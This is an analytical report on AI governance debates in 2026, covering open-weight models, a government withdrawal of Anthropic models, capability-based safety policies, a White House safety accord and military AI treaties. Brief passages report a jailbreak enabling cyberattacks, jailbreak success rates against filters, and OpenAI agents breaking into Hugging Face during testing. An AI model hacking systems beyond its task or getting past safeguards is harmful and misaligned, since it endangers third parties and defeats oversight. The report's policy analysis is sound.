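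Bostrom doesn't recommend building a worldwide surveillance system now, and he warns that a despot could misuse it. The economist Bryan Caplan had raised a more basic problem in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Totalitarian governments have had to compete with freer countries, whose example shows people living under totalitarianism that life could be better. A totalitarian world government would have no such competitors, so it could last much longer. Anyone planning an AI-enabled coup would also have a strong reason to seize a worldwide surveillance system.

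Frontier AI doesn't yet require surveillance on this scale, because training it takes thousands of chips and inspectors can watch data centres instead of people, but this may change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100 chips. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years, and high-end gaming computers could do it less than two years later. The draft's ban on efficiency research could prevent this, but only by restricting what scientists may study and publish.

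### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's answer

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download, modify and run. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). After reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, Microsoft organised an open letter against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

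Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. But its signers argue that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", open to attack and closed to outside examination, and that defenders need models about as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses.

In his reply, which Anthropic published three days later, Amodei denies that the company ever wanted to ban open models. He points out that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or the Chinese army from doing so. He wants tighter chip controls, action against companies that copy models by training on their answers, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that AI could quickly help someone make a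 pandemic virus from widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

The same test can affect open and closed models differently. A closed model can pass because its developer filters dangerous requests and watches for misuse. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a serious test would have to examine the model without them. Open models could therefore fail at a capability level where closed ones pass, and a testing law would then ban the most capable open models without mentioning openness. Amodei cites research that may make open models safer, but the signers have reason to worry until it succeeds.

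*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but expects that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell closed models and only Anthropic, of the three, didn't sign.

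### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards because it is for general use. The government's intervention began ten days after Trump signed an order on AI security.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | Trump orders a "voluntary" review of frontier models, with no licensing requirement |
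| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| Late June | The government lets more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
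| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and access returns the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports government approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 August | The White House finishes the review framework but doesn't publish it |

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that people could use Fable for cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. No independent body was responsible for deciding who was right.

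The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which lets it tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. It has often used such letters to block chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States. American law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

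It isn't clear that using a chatbot counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department has generally required the technology itself, such as its source code, to be released for there to be an export. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The department could argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions, but its own rules don't treat potential access as a release. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, without explaining what those users had to do with a worldwide cutoff. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

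Few people could contest the decision, and customers abroad had even less recourse than those in the United States. Anthropic could have sued but chose to negotiate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that open hostility with the government could have hindered the sale. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the department's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual law for challenging government agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to show that officials broke the statute or the Constitution. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide.

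The White House's June order explicitly denied creating a licensing requirement, but Adam Conner calls the outcome a licensing system in practice in the title of his Lawfare analysis. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examines what remains unknown about the framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, gives his reasons. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. Companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they find it hard to refuse a request. OpenAI delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and went ahead after officials approved. Conner warns that, without public rules, a president could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

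The episode supports both camps' fears. Decelerationists can point out that a company had put a disputed model on sale and that outsiders had no agreed way to check it. Accelerationists can point to a secret letter, uncertain legal authority and privileged access for a selected group. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that large companies could use their status as "trusted partners" to keep out competitors. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify how long one may use a model before the public can.

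In late June, government agencies and selected companies could use Mythos, while the public couldn't use even Fable. This resembles the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, but a restriction caused it rather than the race itself. A slowdown can therefore concentrate power in the way decelerationists want to prevent. However, the White House imposed the restriction and wants fast AI development, so this didn't test any decelerationist plan with legal safeguards.

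The controls also created a reason to collect more data about users. Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't tell who was a foreign national. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the order would have affected far fewer people if the company had recorded nationality. Other companies may decide to ask users for passports.

The formal controls lasted 18 days, which counts against the claim that emergency powers never end. But government review of models before release has outlasted them. Anthropic agreed to give federal officials its frontier models before release, and the review framework was still secret months later. On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued to see the framework (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported that in early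 November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### d/acc: speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands mainly for defence and decentralisation. Buterin wants faster development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others.

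Better defenses could reduce both the concentration of power and the pressure for surveillance. If hospitals, power grids and homes are hard to attack, a company or government with the best AI has less power over everyone else, and officials have less reason to monitor people. For example, an air filter removes a virus whether it came from a laboratory or a sneeze, which makes it less necessary to monitor every biologist.

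The main objection is that defenders and attackers often need the same tools, though this is truer of some technologies than others. Every row below except the last is one of Buterin's examples.

| Technology | Protects against | Usefulness to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light | Airborne disease | Very low |
| Testing sewage for new viruses | Undetected epidemics | Low |
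| Mathematical proof that software works as intended | Many kinds of hacking | Low |
| Notes that users with differing views add to misleading posts | False information | Low, unless someone manipulates the votes |
| AI that finds security holes | Hacking | Very high |

Anthropic first offered an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, which is defensive acceleration. But they could also use it to break into other people's systems, and those outside the group didn't get it. Giving it to everyone would make access fairer but also give attackers the tool. The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that such abilities will spread to other companies and eventually to open models. Serious political disruption would then take fewer people.

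d/acc is therefore most convincing for air filters and verified software, and least convincing for general-purpose AI. It may also be slow, since owners have to fit filters in millions of buildings while AI models improve every few months. It doesn't by itself stop a misaligned superintelligence either.

In early 2025 Buterin proposed a way for governments to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so officials could stop all the chips or none, and couldn't use the system to punish one company or favour another. However, every country would have to trust the chips and the signing bodies, and a false alarm would be extremely expensive.

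### Safeguards that both sides could accept

Published criteria would help companies and the public see whether officials treat everyone alike. Under the June order, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models need review. The agency has reason to keep the exact test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But it could still publish the risks it tests for and the results that would delay a release. Officials could also publish the list of trusted partners and how each one qualified.

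If the government has the power to block a dangerous model, a court should be able to review how it uses that power. A few days before the Fable order, Amodei called for such a power along with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", Rozenshtein reports. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that any such power will become a political tool and prefers voluntary testing. If Congress creates the power anyway, that fear is a good reason to insist on court review.

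Film censorship offers a useful precedent for licensing AI model weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required censors to go to court promptly, prove their case and hold back a film only briefly before a ruling. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system for them to include free-speech protections. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy need not prevent review.

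An order could take effect immediately but expire unless a judge extends it. Emergency orders that federal courts issue without hearing the other side already expire after 14 days unless extended. Under that limit, the Fable order would have expired on 26 June unless the government had shown a judge its evidence. Such a rule would protect the public during a real emergency without leaving a company to bargain for its product's return.

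Expiry dates for whole laws work less reliably. In 2001 Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's power to demand business records, and set it to expire in 2005. Congress kept extending it until 2020. But the approaching 2015 deadline helped force a vote that ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence would find expiry dates hardest to accept, because one missed vote could permit a model that nobody could recall. They could keep the ban permanent and let only its inspection and surveillance powers expire unless legislators renew them. Enforcement could still be weak, but legislators would have to justify the surveillance every few years.

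## Responsible AI in companies: principles, commitments and compliance

Companies can adopt safety conditions without waiting for a legislature or a court. Nearly every large AI company claims to practise responsible AI, the idea that developers may go ahead as long as they meet stated ethical and safety conditions. Both camps could in principle accept this because it sets conditions for development rather than a speed. It lets development continue, as accelerationists want, but gives decelerationists a way to slow it when a company can't meet the conditions.

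### From responsible innovation to responsible AI

Responsible AI grew out of responsible innovation, an approach to governing new technology before anyone knows its effects. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published the best-known version in 2013. An OpenAI model drafted a useful summary of it, which Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University (ASU) edited and published as the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025). The approach makes four demands:

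- **Anticipation.** Innovators think ahead about risks and unintended effects.
- **Reflexivity.** They question their own assumptions and purposes.
- **Inclusion.** The public, experts and affected groups help shape the work.
- **Responsiveness.** Innovators change course when they learn something new or the public objects.

Stilgoe and his co-authors had seen this working on a small scale. British researchers wanted to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground, to test equipment that might one day spray particles to cool the planet. Their funder, a public research council, set five conditions and asked an independent panel to judge whether the team had met them. The panel had no complaint about the trial's safety but wanted more work on public engagement and on where the research might lead. The council postponed the trial, and in 2012 the team cancelled it, partly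 because of a patent dispute.

The council could enforce its conditions because it controlled the money and the researchers didn't choose the panel. An AI company usually writes its own conditions, judges whether it has met them, and funds the work even if it hasn't.

Some people at each end of the debate reject the compromise. Andreessen's manifesto lists "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas it opposes. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows what safeguards would make superintelligence safe, so for them any honest set of conditions amounts to a ban. The compromise is mainly for people in between, and it depends on conditions specific enough to stop something. Principles such as fairness and transparency, which many companies adopted in the late 2010s, are too general to do that.

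### Policies that tie safeguards to capabilities

Anthropic published a more specific kind of policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. These policies work roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability and a threshold for it.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the model needs stronger safeguards.
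4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back. The strictest policies also require it to stop training.

A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a biological or other weapon of mass destruction. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.

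Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. It added filters that check questions and answers for help with such weapons, and it tightened security against theft of the model. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had raised scores only to 42%, and Anthropic released it on the same day with the ordinary safeguards.

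The safeguards probably did some of what responsible AI promises, giving less help to people trying to make a weapon while keeping Opus 4 available to customers. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version of the filters, the share of attempts that got past the model's defences fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the computing needed to run the model rose by about 24%.

But Anthropic controlled every step, including the security standard. Eight days before the launch, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting the model against employees who already had access to the systems holding it. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since insider theft is very hard to prevent. Even so, a requirement is a weak constraint if the company can relax it a week before it applies.

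These policies also tend to focus on release, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A policy can cover internal use too, but then it affects how the company does its own research, which is a much greater burden than filtering customers' questions.

### What became of the promise to halt

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to *TIME*, the new policy commits Anthropic to delay development only if its leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while its competitors pushed ahead.

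The new promise depends on two judgements by the company's leaders, whereas the old one depended on whether safeguards were ready, which tests could help to settle. Under the new promise, a company in second place would never have to delay, however dangerous its models were. Amodei gave an assurance in November that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely, but that condition is much harder to meet than one missing safeguard.

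Anthropic's reasoning fits the collective action problem. It is also useful that, under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on its models' risks and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But people had valued the 2023 promise because it would bind Anthropic when stopping would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic gave it up as competition grew.

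OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. Its revised policy of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the danger had changed and would announce the decision publicly. Still, if each company may lower its standards to match the others, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

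### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". A careful company publishes its safety methods, which others can adopt. Its good practices attract talented staff, so competitors copy them to keep up. The company also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help outsiders oversee the industry.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen something similar with customers and the media.

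The spread of capability policies is the best public evidence for his theory. Anthropic published one in 2023, and by late 2025 twelve companies had one. But only three of the twelve policies appeared before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments got companies to promise such policies by a fixed date. Although Anthropic supplied the model, governments probably did more to get most of the other companies to copy it.

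Recruits can also reward companies only for what they can see. A published policy is visible from outside, but weak security or a hurried test usually isn't, so the race to the top should work better for documents than for daily practice. Competition can weaken commitments too. In OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revision, each company cited what its rivals might do as a reason to promise less.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example reduces the risk from every company's AI by a tenth, but its competition brings dangerous AI forward by a year. If a year of safety research would have removed more than a tenth of the risk, the world would have been safer without Anthropic. Amodei believes his company's record supports the strategy, and he points to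 revenue and commercial leads it has given up. Nobody has measured either effect, so his confidence rests mostly on his own experience.

### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as outside testing, security and research into AI's risks. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score each company's public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

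These figures probably understate what companies do, because a company with excellent security could still score zero if it published nothing about it. They are a fairer measure of accountability, since the public can't put much trust in promises it has no way to check.

The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish their risk thresholds by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve had published a policy by the end of that year. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another. This also suggests that competition between companies had not raised safety standards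 very far.

SaferAI's criteria are demanding, and a young industry might reasonably score below aviation or nuclear power. But companies generally failed to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, even though they had promised in the Seoul text not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. This was one of the most common gaps, and it was serious by any standard.

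Both studies graded documents and disclosures, which say little about what a company does under pressure. Two cases help to fill the gap:

- **OpenAI's computing promise.** In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team the following May. *Fortune* reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.
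- **Google's late safety report.** Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that the early version was experimental.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers practice as well as policy. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five got some form of D. No company scored above D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. The institute isn't neutral, because it organised the statement against superintelligence, but outside experts gave the grades. This edition came out before Anthropic weakened its promise and before the Hugging Face incident.

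### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored warnings months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two employees had warned by email that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints the opening of the article, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

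Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces some of the concerns back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Independent researchers also told the *Times* that they had found bugs exposing staff messages, code and users' chats, and that OpenAI at first ignored their reports.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (roughly, "OpenAI reportedly had staff warnings before its AI got out of control, but executives ignored them"; 杨, 2026) includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns, and acts immediately when researchers report a flaw. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, blamed poor controls and careless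 training but added that other AI companies weren't much better.

The employees spoke to the *Times* anonymously, and the monitoring they wanted might not have stopped the attack. But OpenAI supports their main point by admitting that it should have acted sooner on early signals. In the terms of responsible innovation, OpenAI's staff anticipated the danger, but its executives failed to respond. They put a release date ahead of the warning, and no company rule required them to wait.

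### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The same day, Greg Brockman signed a safety accord for OpenAI at the White House. According to the *Times*, he was also one of the two people who made most of the company's everyday security decisions.

The other signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

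1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls work.
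4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all the others and make sure the company acts on them.

Large banks use a similar arrangement. If the accord had been in force at OpenAI, the two employees' warnings might have reached directors who weren't responsible for the release date. Under the first layer, companies should also prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

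None of the four layers sets a capability at which a company must hold a model back. The auditor checks whether the controls work, but each company decides what the controls are for, so a company could pass its audit by meeting its own low standards. In this respect the accord is less demanding than the policies companies promised at Seoul, though it involves outsiders more.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft. The idea arose at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Huang helped gather support. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. The text had no penalties or timetable.

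The timetable came on 3 December, after the signers met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. The White House now refers to Musk's company as SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team for safety monitoring |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
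| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies have only four weeks to meet the first three deadlines, which is quick for corporate governance, and the easiest steps come first. Auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is even weaker, because the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

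The choice of auditor matters as much as the date. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements would bring it business, but accounting faced the same question about its auditors. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The accord has no equivalent, although California has begun to register AI auditors.

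Officials can put pressure on the signers. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The companies had seen Anthropic lose the use of its two best models for 18 days in June. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and could try to treat a broken safety promise as deception. But this pressure is unpredictable because it works only while the government wants to use it.

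David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu takes this to mean Sacks considered the job done. Amodei called the accord "a start" and two months later proposed a law to follow it. Zuckerberg also called it a start, but describing it that way does not by itself commit anyone to supporting a law.

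The text allows both readings, since it creates no legal duties now but mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this a positive step in many ways, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

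### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means making ethical promises to look responsible and avoid regulation, without changing much. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge famous in 2019, after serving on a European Union expert group that wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI. He had helped draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Industry representatives and others wanted a more positive document, and the final version left out the red lines. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing made in Europe".

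Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, compare researchers who worry most about bias and inequality with those who worry most about losing control of AI. They find that, despite their disagreements, both groups think technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously, and both want strong regulation.

Companies' lobbying is a better test of whether they mean their promises than the promises themselves. A company that sincerely accepts a duty should have little objection to a law that imposes the same duty on its competitors. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to assess severe risks and set thresholds for them. That summer all three opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made safety plans compulsory for the largest models. OpenAI argued that such rules should be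 federal. The bill went beyond the Seoul commitments by also making developers liable for some disasters, so the companies' opposition doesn't prove bad faith, though it does show that they wanted to remain free to change their minds.

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that they prepare the way for law, because legislators can more easily require a practice that several companies already follow than one nobody has tried. Metzinger's own case supports this. The EU's AI Act of 2024 drew on the expert group's guidelines and banned social scoring, one of the red lines he had failed to get into them. The Act exempts military AI, so it does not include his other red line.

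California's SB 53 also turned a voluntary practice into a legal requirement. Companies had already been publishing safety policies, and the law now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI had fought one state's bill in 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

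A company that can be fined for breaking its own policy has a reason to write a vague one. Officials can limit this problem by specifying what a policy must contain. The maximum fine is also tiny for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

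Voluntary practice can also take the place of law. The accord gave senators who disliked mandatory reviews a reason to wait, and it appeared the same day one of them blocked Warner's bill. Voluntary practice is easiest to defend against the charge of ethics washing when a government has set a date for turning it into rules, and the accord's deadlines include no such date.

### Whether responsible innovation can work at high speed

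Even a company that sincerely wants to develop AI responsibly may lack the time to do so. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative tested responsible innovation against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to improve itself and governments race for advantage, and concluded that the approach may be "structurally inadequate" in such a world. Responsible innovation relies on consultation, which takes time and openness, but in the scenario breakthroughs come monthly and companies keep them secret. The initiative compares companies' capability policies to emergency brakes, but notes that companies police their own compliance and that competition or national security could undo the policies.

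The report is an argument about a scenario, and much of it is an AI model's summary of other people's work. But its prediction about capability policies has held up well so far. The report appeared in April 2025, and within a year both OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their policies with competitors in mind.

Speed makes some of the four demands harder to meet than others. A company can anticipate dangers quickly, since it can test a model in days and use AI to help. It can also respond quickly, as Anthropic did when it shut off two models within hours of a government order. OpenAI's staff gave their warnings months before the attack, so lack of time wasn't the main obstacle in that case. Reflexivity is harder to hurry, because people under pressure to meet a release date rarely stop to ask whether they should build the product at all.

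Inclusion takes the longest. Taiwan's parliament acted four months after the one-day citizens' assembly, and in 2026 Anthropic finished three new internal models in about the same time. If a public consultation on a model took that long, the model would be out of date before anyone could act on the results. The public could still help set general thresholds in advance, such as how much help with weapons a model may give, and leave testing each model to experts.

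The report's remedies go well beyond voluntary responsibility and include caps on computing power, an international inspectorate and emergency moratoria. Decelerationists already want most of these. Some conditions of responsible AI take a minimum amount of time to meet, even though responsible AI was supposed to make the question of speed unnecessary. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days might give auditors enough time but would be too short for most public consultations.

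## Responsible AI between states: shared principles and military use

Governments also make promises about responsible AI, but the most widely signed ones leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes. Military AI is the hardest test of these promises, because a government that accepts a limit on a weapon may give up something it would want in a war.

### The OECD and UNESCO principles

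The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Five of them apply to everyone who builds or runs AI. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be transparent, be safe and secure, and have someone accountable for it. Under the other five, governments should invest in research, support a market for AI, adapt their policies, train workers and cooperate with one another. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

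UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, followed in November 2021 with a longer text that is more specific in places. The agency recommended that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people not normally hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

| | OECD principles | UNESCO recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who adopted them | 42 countries in 2019; 47 adherents, including the EU, by the 2024 revision | All 193 member states in 2021 |
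| United States | Yes | Not a member in 2021; rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave at the end of 2026 |
| China and Russia | No, but both backed G20 principles based on them in 2019 | Yes |
| Tracking | A public database of national AI policies, and periodic reports to the OECD's council | Assessments of each country's readiness, and national reports every four years |
| Speed | No limit; governments should ease the move from research to use | No limit; uses should be proportionate to a legitimate aim |

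An accelerationist government could accept all ten OECD principles without changing its plans, and the advice on moving AI from research to use favours speed. A decelerationist could argue that the safety principle requires holding back a dangerous model, but the principles don't specify how safe a model must be. The tracking can show that a country has written an AI strategy, but not that the country's AI is safe.

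UNESCO's text shows that states can agree to even specific wording at little risk. Chinese police were using facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, well before 2021, and China still joined the consensus on a text that rejects mass surveillance. UNESCO can't penalise a member for ignoring it.

### What states have accepted on military AI

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention leave out defence, so governments have discussed military AI elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the first summit, in The Hague, the United States proposed a separate text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The UN General Assembly votes on non-binding resolutions. Talks on a possible treaty take place in Geneva under the Convention on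 Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as booby traps.

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The other texts cover military AI more broadly, including software that sorts intelligence or plans deliveries.

In the table, three numbers in a row are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

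| Text | Support | US | China | Russia | What supporters accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague Call to Action, February 2023 | Over 50 states | Yes | Yes | No | To keep talking; it also invites states to write national strategies |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | 58 states by late 2024 | Yes | No | No | Ten measures, including legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch systems off |
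| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Over 60 states | Yes | No | No | Humans stay responsible, and control all actions critical to using nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained | No | A new forum for discussion |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Not opposed | No | Informal talks in Geneva |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained | No | To finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
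| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | Not opposed | No | Humans keep control of nuclear command systems |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 states at the summit, 45 later | No | No | No | 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | 128 states, by consensus | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | To draft an instrument by 2028, binding or not |

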